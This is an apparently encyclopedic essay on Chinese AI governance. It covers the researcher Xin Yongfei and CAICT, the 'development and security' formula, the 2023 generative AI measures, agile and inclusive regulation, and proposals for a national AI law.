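# Xin Yongfei on balancing development and security in Chinese AI governance

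## Who Xin Yongfei is and where he speaks from

Xin Yongfei (辛勇飞) is a Chinese policy researcher associated with the view that artificial intelligence (AI) governance must serve both development and security. Regulators who hold this view try to keep the industry growing while containing its dangers, without giving up either aim for the other.

The view is also the official line of the Chinese state. "Balancing development and security" (统筹发展和安全) is a policy formula under which officials plan growth and the control of threats together. The word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and it includes political stability and the control of online content. Xi Jinping gave a version of the formula at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, when he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. People's Daily's *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”* (2026), a commentary on that speech,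 treats the horse as an illustration of the formula. Because Xi and Xin use the same terms, a sentence about balance from someone in Xin's position could be his own judgement, his institute's line or his ministry's.

The main source on Xin's career is *Xin Yongfei*, a short biography published in 2017 by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms. Xin was then a senior engineer and vice director of the policy and economy research department at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body tied to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). He sat on the business and management advisory group of a communications committee under MIIT and on another advisory group for internet applications. He also belonged to the equipment manufacturing committee of the China Institute of Communications, a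 professional society.

His research projects came from MIIT and from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. He had taken part in policy work on Made in China 2025, a 2015 plan to move Chinese manufacturing into high technology, and on "Internet Plus", a programme from the same year to bring the internet into older industries. ITU does not say what he did on either, so his role could have been anything from drafting a chapter to attending a consultation.

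ITU lists his research fields as the information and communications industry, high-tech industrial policy and the use of information technology in manufacturing. AI is not on the list, but that proves little, because the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the country's first national AI development plan only in July 2017. The list does show that his background was in industrial policy, where the usual problem is how to build an industry.

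The traceable record on Xin himself ends there. It contains no dated source for any later post, so his current post remains unconfirmed. It also contains no speech, signed article, press quotation or official commentary by him on AI governance. Such texts may well exist on the websites of CAICT, the internet regulator and the state press, where commentaries of this kind usually appear. Until one is found, anyone reconstructing his views has to rely on what CAICT and the state have published, which is better evidence of the setting he worked in than of Xin himself.

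Xin Guobin, whom UNIDO's *Xin Guobin* lists as a deputy minister at MIIT, is a different man from Xin Yongfei. Several of Xin Yongfei's colleagues at CAICT appear in texts on AI governance, but their views are not necessarily his. Cheng Ying was one of the experts who drafted a proposed AI law in 2024, which circulated among legal scholars as Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Guo Sumin and Hu Naying contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*.

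### CAICT and the ministry above it

CAICT's *新基建产品手册* (2020), a manual of its products and services for digital infrastructure, describes the academy as a research institution directly under MIIT. The Chinese term is *shiye danwei*, or public institution. Universities and public hospitals have the same status, which means the state runs them but they are not government departments. CAICT therefore cannot issue regulations itself. It exerts influence through the work that surrounds regulation, and the manual lists strategy, planning, policy, standards, and testing and certification as fields in which it has supported the state.

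An industry group founded in September 2026 shows how CAICT's tie to MIIT works in practice. China wanted a domestic group to match ION-2030, ITU's framework for future optical-network standards. Zhu (2026) reported in *推进新一代通信网建设，多家通信运营商发声* that an MIIT department guided the work and CAICT led the preparations. The core members include China's main telecoms operators and the equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. They are to agree on a common technical route, make the Chinese supply chain more self-reliant and enlarge the market at home and abroad. CAICT's job in such a group is to get companies to agree on aims the ministry already holds.

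CAICT's other work is varied. DoNews' *中国信通院*, a trade-press index of news about the academy, ranges from monthly counts of phone shipments (21.9 million in September 2026, down 21.7 percent from a year earlier) to reports on the wireless economy and network security. ITU recognised one of CAICT's laboratories as a testing laboratory in October 2022. In March 2023 CAICT began building a benchmark for large language models because, it said, the existing datasets and tests were mostly in English. It has also published on AI governance since at least 2021, when it issued a white paper on trustworthy AI. Its latest long work on the subject is *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance.

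Few Chinese institutions are involved in AI policy in so many ways, and CAICT's staff are well placed to know which duties companies can actually meet. But the academy also has a stake in the outcome, because it drafts standards and tests products and so gains work whenever the state decides to govern through standards and tests. When someone from CAICT recommends those tools, the recommendation should be taken seriously, but with slight caution.

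CAICT is also large, and several parts of it work on AI. Its AI Institute has its own safety and governance department, according to AI Standards Hub's *Naying Hu*. Hu works in that department and leads a governance group within the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association of companies and research bodies. Xin's department in 2017 was the one for policy and economics. A CAICT report on AI safety may have had no input from Xin's department, and there is no basis for attributing it to him unless it carries his name.

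### The industry ministry and the internet regulator

MIIT both promotes and regulates China's technology industry, and much of what it says publicly is promotional. In the UNIDO profile, the ministry describes its role as promoting the industrial and information technology sectors and supporting emerging technologies. At a communications exhibition in Beijing in September 2026, one of its vice ministers urged the industry to combine AI with telecoms, upgrade its networks faster, and study early how AI would change them, as Zhou (2026) reported in *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级*.

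The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approaches AI through its role in controlling online content, and it is the lead regulator of generative AI services offered to the public. It has separate bureaus for the rule of law online and for law enforcement and supervision. BNU Law School's *Build a Clean Cyberspace with Good Laws and Sound Governance* (2025) describes a forum that both bureaus helped organise in Hefei in June 2025, and the forum's title gives a fair idea of the CAC's concerns.

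Both kinds of institution were involved in making China's rules on generative AI. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that covered generative AI from development to public service. Kawashima (2025) calls the draft extremely control-minded in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study of the balance between regulation and innovation in these rules. Three months later the CAC and six other departments, including MIIT and the planning agency, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Kawashima describes the final text as an abrupt turn towards innovation.

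Seven departments issued the Interim Measures, which were softer than the draft from a single regulator. MIIT may have pushed for the change, since the timing fits and it had a motive as a ministry that promotes the industry. But the Ministry of Public Security also signed the measures, and we cannot tell from the signatures who argued for which change.

The CAC supports AI development as well as restraint. Its chief engineer, Wu Dong, told a forum in Wuzhen in November 2025 that China would keep prioritizing AI development in its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*). The CAC also joined MIIT and the planning agency in issuing a plan for new communications networks in late 2026. The CAC and MIIT differ in jurisdiction and emphasis, but both talk about balancing development and security. Because CAICT is under MIIT, its researchers will probably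 start from the needs of industry, but that doesn't determine what they will say about any particular rule.

### How much a remark is worth

Chinese agencies often accompany a new policy with commentaries by outside specialists, known as "expert interpretation" (专家解读). *中国信通院张海懿：加快融合网络创新发展，建强新一代通信网* (2026), published in the newspaper 人民邮电报 almost immediately after the plan for communications networks, presents the views of CAICT's Zhang Haiyi in a series of expert comments on the plan. If Xin has written about an AI rule, this is a likely format.

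A researcher's remarks are closest to the state when the agency that issued a rule publishes the researcher's interpretation of it. The agency has chosen the author and has presumably found nothing in the text to object to. The interpretation is therefore good evidence of how officials want companies to understand the rule, but it may leave out the author's doubts, which an agency has little reason to print. It also lacks legal force. Under the State Council's regulations on rule-making, only the body that made a departmental rule has the power to interpret it, and that body's formal interpretation has the same effect as the rule. The Interim Measures are a departmental rule, so a CAICT researcher can explain them but cannot settle what they require.

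The speaker's post matters more than the platform when interpreting a conference speech. When Wu Dong promised priority for AI development, he spoke as a senior official of the regulator concerned. A vice director of a CAICT department could say the same thing at the same forum without committing anyone to that priority. The host and audience also matter, because speakers have reason to emphasize growth at a trade exhibition and order at a cyber law forum. Many speeches also reach the public only as a reporter's summary, which may leave out caveats.

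Press quotations are the least reliable evidence. In April, the World Internet Conference (2026) carried an article that quotes a CAICT speaker, whom it calls Yu, on users who underestimate the risks of AI. The article then attributes to both CAICT and the speaker an estimate that mainstream language models "still have 15 to 30 percent of safety-related issues" left to address. A reader cannot tell whether the number comes from a published CAICT test or a remark on the day, or what it is a percentage of. A quotation like this can show that someone raised a subject, but it is too weak to support a detailed claim about doctrine.

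A signed article gives the best view of what its author is prepared to defend, because it makes the argument at length and under the author's name. State media sometimes note that the views in an article are the author's and not necessarily their own. The state broadcaster CGTN placed such a note above Xiao (2026), *China's vision for global AI governance*, an article by a vice dean at Tsinghua University. The note does not make the author an independent critic, because editors still choose what to print, but it does mean that nobody should quote the article as CGTN's position, let alone the government's.

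A researcher's remarks in any of these forms are not state policy. Authorised bodies set policy through laws, rules and plans, and a researcher's remarks get their authority from matching it. Their date therefore matters a great deal. If Xin called for a lighter rule before the CAC revised its draft in 2023, he may have been giving advice that somebody took. If he made the same call a month after the Interim Measures appeared, he would have been explaining a decision already made. When a CAICT researcher repeats that development and security must go together, readers learn almost nothing about his own views, because he is expected to say it. They learn more when he says which risk should come first, or which duty a small company should be spared.

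## What balancing development and security means

Chinese leaders paired development with security before they had an AI policy. In April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, Xi Jinping presented a "holistic" concept of national security that covered politics, the economy, culture and technology as well as military defence. He told the commission that development is the foundation of security and security is the condition for development. The 2017 Party Congress made balancing the two a major principle of government, and in 2020 the party leadership included it in its guidance for the next five-year plan.

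Xi applied the idea to AI in October 2018, when he told a study session of the Politburo, the party's leading body, that the technology had to be safe, reliable and controllable. The Politburo held another session on AI in April 2025, and much of it concerned growth. In the readout translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Xi called for more computing infrastructure, wider data sharing and innovation led by companies. He also said policy support was very important because AI was a new field. Six months later, the legislature put both aims into one article of the Cybersecurity Law. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the new Article 20 provides for state support for AI research, data and computing power, along with better ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight.

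The most authoritative recent statement of this balance is Xi's speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) summarises its four topics: openness and innovation, risk, the diversity of civilizations, and the role of the United Nations. On risk, Xi called for AI to be secure, controllable and always under human control, but he also urged countries not to overstretch the concept of national security in AI. That was probably a message to Washington, which restricts chip exports to China, but it also means that Chinese leaders recognise that there can be too much security.

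CAICT's wording stays close to the leaders'. Its report on AI safety governance, dated January 2026, starts from the State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, under which innovation and application are supposed to drive each other like a flywheel. CAICT argues that industry can grow sustainably only with a "security core" inside the "development flywheel". The image is new, but Xi expressed the same idea in 2014. CAICT adds more in the practical detail. It explains why AI is harder to secure than ordinary networks or data (the risks take more forms, the defences are immature and testing is harder) and offers companies a framework for action. Any contribution of Xin's own would also have to be in such details, because the party had already set out the general principle.

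### Three ways to read the formula

The formula leaves open what officials should do when growth and security conflict. For example, a company might want to release a commercially valuable model even though its own tests show that the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

Officials might trade development and security against each other. They would estimate the benefits and dangers of a release and allow it if the benefits were large enough, so no danger would be unacceptable in principle. Yao Xu, a scholar at Fudan University, writes partly in these terms in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao 2025), which describes an objective of seizing the opportunities of rapid progress while guarding against the risks of unchecked development. But Yao also uses a party phrase about working with two hands, both of them strong, which implies that neither goal has to be sacrificed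 for the other.

Officials might instead treat security as a condition of development. They would tell the company to fix the model first, because an industry that causes disasters will lose the public's trust and stop growing. CAICT's flywheel expresses this view, as does Xinhua's commentary *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), which says that development needs speed and rests on steadiness. Li, reporting from the Wuzhen forum, describes security as the lifeline of development. Economic Daily's *Balancing AI Innovation and Governance* (2026) calls security and innovation two wings of one body, an image Xi used in 2014 for cybersecurity and the spread of information technology. In *人工智能法*, an academic roundtable on whether China needs an AI law, Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call security and development "dialectically unified", meaning that each depends on the other.

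This reading is less protective than it sounds, because Xi's 2014 sentence also calls development the foundation of security. By that logic, a country that falls behind in AI is insecure, so an official could approve the risky model on security grounds.

Balancing the two could also mean putting development first, provided that a fixed minimum of security is met. Officials would list the harms that no benefit can excuse and block any model that threatens one of them. Otherwise, the company would get the benefit of the doubt. Xu and Zhang (2024) recommend a clear minimum of this kind in *人工智能立法*, which compares EU law with China's options. They argue that without one, officials may treat everything as a security matter and so harm innovation.

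Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, came close to this position in April 2026. "The priority remains to promote its development," she said of AI in the article carried by the World Internet Conference, adding that this required balance. MIIT's plans have a similar order. Qianlong's *"十五五"如何推动人工智能产业健康有序发展？* (2026) reports that vice minister Xin Guobin presented four areas of work for 2026 to 2030 at a press conference in August: technical supply, applications, the business environment and, last, security. The order of a list is weak evidence of priorities, and his security item had some substance: risk monitoring, a database of product vulnerabilities, and research on aligning AI with human values.

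On balance, the leaders' speeches best fit the view that security is a condition of development. This is to be expected in speeches, since that view lets the speaker avoid saying which goal would give way. Officials with a programme to carry out tend to put development first. The texts offer the least support for an open trade-off between the two goals, though regulators may well make such trade-offs in private.

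### What "security" covers

What a floor of security requires depends on which harms it covers, and *anquan* covers an unusually wide range. The national standard for generative AI services, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, first lists content that violates "core socialist values", the party's official list of public values, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. It also sets procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. A chatbot that criticises the leadership and one that leaks someone's medical records are therefore both failures of *anquan*, although most safety engineers abroad would call only the leak a safety problem.

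Loss of human control over AI entered this list later, and mainly through experts. In mid-2025 AI Safety in China reported that the country's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms and left out the emerging risks of the most advanced models. The newsletter had also taken a national security essay's call that year for "safe, reliable and controllable" technology as a hint of concern about loss of control. The phrase is weak evidence of that concern, because it dates from at least 2018 and "controllable" can also mean free of dependence on foreign suppliers in Chinese technology policy. AI Safety in China found that experts were driving the discussion of such risks at the Wuzhen conference in November 2025, and that the official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI.

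Attention from China's top leaders has since become more visible. Xi explicitly mentioned human control in a July 2026 speech, and Xinhua's commentary on it compared AI without governance to a horse without reins that could turn wild. In September, *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biological threats. The official meaning of security now includes these risks, but they are much less visible in the binding rules on generative AI, which date from 2023 and mostly concern content and data.

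### The Interim Measures, from draft to final text

Those rules are a good test of the three readings because the CAC published a draft and then changed it. Public comment on the April draft closed on 10 May 2023, according to Zhong Lun's *要点解析* (2023), a law firm's bilingual guide. The CAC approved the measures at an internal meeting on 23 May, less than two weeks later. The final Interim Measures took effect on 15 August. If the text of 23 May was close to the final one, the CAC revised the draft very quickly.

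The opening articles of the final text added language on both development and security. Article 1 adds the Science and Technology Progress Law to the legal basis and the protection of national security to the purposes. Article 3 commits the state to "placing equal emphasis on development and security", in a sentence that was not in the draft. It also calls for inclusive and prudent regulation, which gives a new industry room to grow, and for tiered regulation, which matches duties to risk.

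The change of scope probably helped industry most. The draft applied to anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the public in China. Article 2 of the final text exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the law firm Han Kun, wrote in *平衡与发展* that they expected this to lighten the burden of developing models considerably and to reassure companies that wanted AI only for their own staff.

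The CAC also replaced several guarantees with duties to make an effort, as the side-by-side table in Cai (2023), *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, shows. The draft required a provider to guarantee that its training data were true, accurate, objective and diverse, which nobody can do for data covering a large part of the internet. The final text requires providers to take effective measures to improve the data in those respects, and keeps the duties to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and obtain consent for personal information.

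Similarly, the draft required generated content to be true and accurate, whereas the final text requires providers to take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable. The draft also gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat a prohibited answer. The final text has no such deadline, but a provider that finds illegal content must now report it to the authorities as well as remove it and correct the model.

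PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) points out that the final text drops the draft's fines and the power to terminate a service. Where no other law supplies a penalty, regulators warn the provider and order it to correct the fault, and they can suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious. The deleted fine was at most 100,000 yuan, so dropping the power to terminate a service was the larger concession. Other laws still apply, and the Personal Information Protection Law alone allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a company's annual turnover.

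The final text kept the draft's limits on political content. Providers may not generate material that incites subversion of state power or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads harmful falsehoods, among other things. The CAC removed a vague ban on content that might disturb the economic or social order, but added bans on content that harms the national image or social stability. Providers still bear legal responsibility as producers of the content. The draft required a security assessment before any public launch. The final text requires one only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society, which usually include general-purpose chatbots.

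Of the three readings, development above a fixed floor fits these changes best. The CAC relaxed its requirements on data quality, accuracy and deadlines but kept those on political content. If it had been trading the two goals freely, it would probably have relaxed the political requirements too, given how much the industry stood to gain. Security as a condition of development fits less well, because accurate data and reliable answers are part of security in the official account, and the CAC relaxed the requirements for both. A defender of that reading could fairly reply that requirements nobody can meet don't improve security.

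### Whether the formula decides anything

Sceptics can object that the formula gives no guidance because it could justify any decision. If the CAC had kept the April draft, for example, officials could have defended it in the same terms, as strict rules that would let the industry grow on solid ground. Nor is it obvious how the formula would settle harder questions. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' responses to the 2026 conference, asks what governments should do when AI needs training data but AI agents strain the rules on consent and on limiting the use of data, and "equal emphasis" does not answer that question.

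The best reply is that the 2023 revision added the sentence about equal emphasis together with specific, lighter duties, which suggests that the formula had practical effects. Zhang, Zeng and Liu (2023) make a broader claim in *中国式治理现代化视域下的人工智能治理* that would support this. They argue that in Chinese AI governance, new ideas come first, and institutions and capacities change in response.

The timing fits, but it does not establish the cause. Xi had set out the logic nine years before the CAC wrote its draft, yet the draft was still severe. Duan, Cai and Jin credit public comments with much of the revision, and by then Chinese companies were also rushing to compete with ChatGPT. The formula more plausibly helped people who already wanted lighter rules. Because the party leadership had endorsed both aims, they could argue for development in terms that a security regulator could not reject. If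 so, the formula had some influence over specific clauses, but much less than its prominence suggests.

The revision is a weaker reply to critics who point out that China is lenient towards AI companies while keeping strict political control, and it largely confirms their point. It gave companies more room to experiment without giving their users more freedom to ask about forbidden subjects. This is consistent if officials put development first once minimum security requirements are met, because those requirements are then largely political limits. But foreign readers would be wrong to take "inclusive" to mean liberal.

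The minimum requirements may also be enforced unevenly. In its introduction to the national standard, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the more stringent measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. If that is right, personal data and copyright may get weaker protection than the written rules require, even at companies that police political content closely.

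## Agile governance and inclusive, prudent regulation

Officials who put development first once a minimum of security is met still have to decide when to step in and how fast to change the rules. Chinese policy texts often pair two terms for these decisions. Inclusive and prudent regulation (包容审慎监管) concerns how much room a new industry gets before the state acts. Agile governance (敏捷治理) concerns how fast the state changes its rules and how large each change is.

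Liu Quan (2022), in a study of its legal logic titled *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, describes inclusive and prudent regulation as a search for a dynamic balance between efficiency and safety. Under this approach, the government gives new kinds of business time to develop and room to make mistakes, then intervenes in proportion to the public risk. Wang (2025), writing on AI in Hebei University's journal, counts flexible response and dynamic adjustment among the core features of agile governance.

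How quickly a regulator acts is separate from how tolerant it is. China's internet regulator published severe draft rules on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Antitrust regulation, by contrast, was tolerant but slow. The Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in 2008, and the legislature did not amend it until 2022, by which time several Chinese internet platforms had become some of the largest companies in the world.

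People often blur agile governance with inclusive and prudent regulation. In the 2024 roundtable on an AI law by Yang and colleagues, Cheng Ying, an engineer at CAICT's institute for policy and economics, described agile governance as joint effort by government and companies, control while a product is being developed and used, and lenient treatment afterwards for companies that comply. The lenient treatment belongs to inclusive and prudent regulation. Cheng's institute appears to be the unit where Xin was vice director in 2017, so this description is the closest guide to how people around him use the terms. A CAICT researcher who praises agile governance may therefore want faster rules, softer rules or both.

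### From WeChat to the platform crackdown

"Inclusive and prudent" became a policy phrase during the rise of China's internet platforms. In June 2017 Li Keqiang, then premier, recalled the loud opposition to WeChat when the messaging app was new. He said the government had decided to watch first and regulate later, and that under the old methods WeChat might not have existed.

In 2019 the State Council turned this attitude into guidance for the platform economy. Officials were to write suitable rules for businesses they understood and allow an "observation period" for those they could not yet judge. They were to regulate strictly where the potential harm was serious and shut down illegal operations. Chongqing's *关于促进平台经济规范健康发展的实施意见* (2020), the city's plan for carrying out the guidance, set the goal of cultivating a group of platform companies with national influence.

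The principle also has a basis in law. Liu Quan traces it to Article 55 of a State Council regulation on the business environment, in force since January 2020, and to the five-year plan adopted in 2021. Article 55 requires officials to leave new industries enough room to develop while ensuring quality and safety. Officials may not ban a new industry as a shortcut or leave it unregulated. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025) sees a similar logic in China's AI policy, which it calls "prudent but accommodative".

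In November 2020, ten months after Article 55 took effect, regulators began a crackdown on the platforms by halting the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The following April, the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for pressing merchants not to sell on rival platforms, a practice it said began in 2015. In July 2021, the CAC opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi, days after Didi listed in New York.

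Some observers at the time thought the state was acting as a prudent regulator should. Caixin's *The Era of Close Platform Economy Supervision Has Arrived* (2021), an editorial in the Chinese business press, argued that problems had built up over several years and that regulators had to act decisively. On this view, the observation period had ended because the platforms were no longer new and officials could see that some of what they were doing was harmful.

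That defends the decision to intervene, but not its timing or manner. If Alibaba had been abusing its position since 2015, the state had tolerated known misconduct by a mature company for five years, which is close to leaving it unregulated. Companies also had little warning of what the limits were. The market regulator did not publish draft guidelines for sorting platforms by function and size until October 2021, almost a year after it began enforcement (translated in DigiChina's *Guidelines for Internet Platform Categorization and Grading*, 2021).

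The leadership changed course in 2022. According to Liu Hang and Wu Hemao's *如何把握平台经济“常态化监管”的重点?*, the Politburo called on 29 April for completing the "rectification" of platforms and moving to "normalised" regulation. Less than three weeks later, Vice Premier Liu He promised support for the industry after what Caixin's *China’s Vice Premier Vows Support for Digital Platforms* (2022) called a year-long clampdown. According to ChinaFile, officials had already asked in March for regulation that was "standardized, transparent, and predictable". The request suggests that the leadership thought regulation lacked those qualities, although a weak economy under Covid lockdowns also gave it reason to reassure companies.

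On balance, the crackdown broke the principle. Regulators were too tolerant before 2020 and too abrupt afterwards. Liu Quan had identified the underlying weakness, which is that a rule that lets officials choose when and how far to intervene also leaves companies unsure what to expect. He recommends open decision-making, trials and stronger supervision of the regulators themselves. In *中国互联网平台的反垄断监管*, Chen, Chen and Yang (2024) offer a simpler test, that regulators should be lenient about a platform's size and strict about its conduct. If the state had announced that test in 2015, Alibaba would have known that it could grow but could not tie merchants to its site.

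### Small rules in quick succession

China's first narrow AI rules, the provisions on recommendation algorithms, came out of the crackdown on the platforms. The CAC issued them at the end of 2021, while the crackdown was still under way. The rules that followed are the main evidence that China practises agile governance.

Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, helped develop the idea of agile governance. A national expert committee that he chairs made it one of its eight principles for AI in 2019. In *Agile Governance* (2026), an episode of the Sinica podcast, Kuo asked him how it differs from light regulation. Xue said that officials ordinarily make a rule by gathering evidence, trying to leave no gaps, and consulting experts and stakeholders on the text. With AI, he said, the technology has changed by the time they finish, so they have to move fast and give up on being comprehensive or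 accurate about everything.

Xue also wants officials and companies to stop treating each other as enemies in a game of cat and mouse. At a March 2024 forum in Beijing, which the China Development Research Foundation summarised in *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), he had argued that companies do not know what worries the government most and the government does not know what risks the technology carries, so both may be equally ignorant. If he is right, cooperation is partly a way for regulators to learn. But it also lets companies influence the rules, and a regulator that relies on them for information may find it hard to refuse them.

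Chinese lawyers call the resulting method "small-incision" legislation. The Legal 500's 2026 guide, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, sets out the sequence.

| Subject of the rule | In force | Worry behind it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 2022 | Hidden influence over opinion and behaviour | File influential algorithms with the regulator; let users switch off personalisation |
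| Synthetic media | 2023 | Deepfakes and cloned voices | Verify users' identities; mark synthetic content |
| Generative AI | 2023 | Unlawful or false output; use of personal data | Govern training data; review content; file public services |
| Content labelling | September 2025 | People cannot tell machine-made content from human work | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata |
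| Human-like AI services | July 2026 | Emotional dependence and manipulation | Disclose that the service is AI; protect minors |

The later rules build on the earlier ones, much as they should under Xue's method. The CAC created a filing system for recommendation algorithms and then used it for synthetic media and generative AI. It first required marks on synthetic content in the 2023 deepfake rules, and two years later it added a common labeling system and required platforms to check for the labels.

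The CAC's record on speed is mixed. It took several years to regulate recommendation algorithms, which were common by the late 2010s, but its rules on generative AI took effect within nine months of ChatGPT's release.

Regulators have been slower to revise rules than to add them. The 2023 measures on generative AI are still called "interim" more than three years later. In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu of Fudan University said that nearly 800 models had gone through filing, and that whether to reform the procedure was worth discussing. If the method were as agile as its supporters say, regulators would probably have settled that question already.

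As rules accumulate, they also start to overlap. In 2024 Cheng reported that companies commonly complained they could not tell how the assessment of large models related to the ethics review of new technology. In March 2026 the state set a separate binding procedure for AI ethics review, with internal committees and outside experts for some high-risk work. That may have clarified the review, but it also gave companies another procedure to follow.

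AI enforcement still resembles the earlier enforcement against internet platforms in some ways. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against AI services that had skipped filing, neglected labels or spread harmful falsehoods. The campaign was much less of a shock than the events of 2020 because the duties were already in writing, but companies still had reason to wonder why it began that month.

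### Whether China needs one AI law

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it was preparing to submit a draft AI law to the national legislature. That August, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law, which it later revised. A second group of scholars, including Cheng, released the draft translated as Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law* in March 2024. Its Article 4 commits the state to "inclusive and prudential supervision" and, in a single sentence, to both innovation and safety.

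Supporters of a single law think the narrow rules are no longer enough. Zhou Hui, who worked on the model law, argued at the roundtable that the existing rules rank too low in the legal system and cover too little. He wanted one authority in charge of AI, so that companies would not answer to several regulators for the same thing. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue added that the risks of generative AI had become fairly stable and easy to classify, which would make a unified law feasible.

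Cheng argued for a law mainly as a way to help industry. Cheng wanted it to relax copyright limits on training data, offer tax relief, divide liability between the makers of foundation models and the companies that build on them, and exempt small firms from some duties. Cheng feared that equal treatment would favour large companies, because small ones often knew little about the rules. Several of these changes need the legislature, since a ministry cannot rewrite the Copyright Law or the tax code. One would expect a researcher under the industry ministry to take this position, and it shows that people can support a comprehensive law without supporting stricter control.

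Yao disagrees, saying that a "comprehensive, all-encompassing law is by no means the best path". He points to the EU, which passed its AI Act early and then struggled to apply the provisions on high-risk systems. He would rather adjust the existing rules "fast in small steps". Later developments have also weakened Zhao and Zhou's view that the risks had stabilised. By 2026 Chinese regulators were writing rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and for artificial companions.

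The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Cheng wanted a broadly drafted law that left the details for self-driving cars and medicine to sector rules and provided for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. Zheng Zhifeng, another contributor, wanted the law to leave deliberate gaps where there was no consensus. Yao accepts that clear limits reduce uncertainty and so help companies innovate, which is a good argument for putting at least some of them in a statute. The remaining dispute is whether a short framework law would stay short once every ministry and industry had asked for a clause.

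The government has so far chosen to regulate AI in small steps. The Legal 500 reports that the legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft had appeared by about mid-2026. Because the legislature normally reads a bill three times over several months, China is very unlikely to have a comprehensive AI law by the end of 2026.

### Harm that regulators cannot correct

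Agile governance and inclusive regulation both depend on being able to correct mistakes. If a recommendation algorithm treats people unfairly, the CAC can order the company to change it. But improving the rules afterward will not undo the damage if a model helps someone release a dangerous virus. A developer also cannot recall a model after making its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) publicly available for download.

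Some of the 2024 proposals were most lenient on open-source models. Han Xuzhi wanted the AI law to exclude free open-source models, and Cheng wanted to exempt open-source models from legal liability. Their reason was that a developer can hardly control what strangers do with a copy. But that lack of control also makes a dangerous release irreversible, so it is a poor reason for having no check before release.

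Defenders of incremental regulation can reply that early rules would target the wrong risks. The British scholar David Collingridge observed in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and that by the time they know more, it has become hard to control. China's record supports this. A strict AI law written in early 2023 would probably have focused on the truthfulness and politics of chatbots and barely covered agents or biological weapons.

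Xue's 2024 remarks also include a weaker defence of agile governance. According to the foundation's summary, he said that preventing AI risks costs far more than the harm they might cause. This may be true of a misleading advertisement, but nobody could say it with confidence about a pandemic. Li Meng, speaking at another discussion recorded by the China Development Research Foundation, called for agile governance to stop AI from escaping human control. Revising rules quickly would help with that only if officials were warned in time to act.

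The reply about wrong risks is convincing against a long, detailed code, but much less so against prior checks on a few dangers that officials have already named. Even an advocate of agile governance who told China Daily that governance should not act as a brake called for "guardrails" and clear red lines on safety. China already uses prior checks, including the security assessment for influential chatbots and the outside review that the new ethics rules can require for highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings. Regulators evidently do not think they must wait for harm when they consider the danger serious enough.

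Zhou's model law would extend this approach. Developers would need a licence for activities on a "negative list", while services outside the list would only have to file once they had enough users. The list could be short, and officials could revise it as they learned more, so the scheme is compatible with agile governance. However, under China's Administrative Licensing Law a ministry's own rules cannot create a licence, so the legislature or the State Council would have to act. The CAC could not introduce the licensing requirement by itself, although it can keep issuing narrow rules quickly.

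## Risk tiers, technical standards and industry self-discipline

A negative list works only if officials can identify which uses of AI are dangerous enough to go on it. Chinese policy does this through tiered regulation (分类分级), which sorts AI systems by type and level of risk and sets duties to match. Technical standards specify what companies must do to meet those duties. Industry self-discipline (行业自律), meaning commitments and codes that companies adopt through associations, covers risks that no rule yet addresses.

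The Interim Measures require the provider of a public chatbot to use lawful training data. A national standard sets how much unlawful material a data source may contain before the provider has to reject it. No rule requires the provider to study the dangers of more advanced models, but the provider may have promised to do so. CAICT promotes regulation, standards and voluntary commitments, and helps to run the last two.

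### How China grades risk

The national approach to grading AI systems comes from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) recommended sorting systems by their features, functions and uses. Version 2.0, from September 2025, grades a system by its setting, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. It also added loss of control to the list of risks, as the business publication China Briefing notes. Both versions are non-binding guidance.

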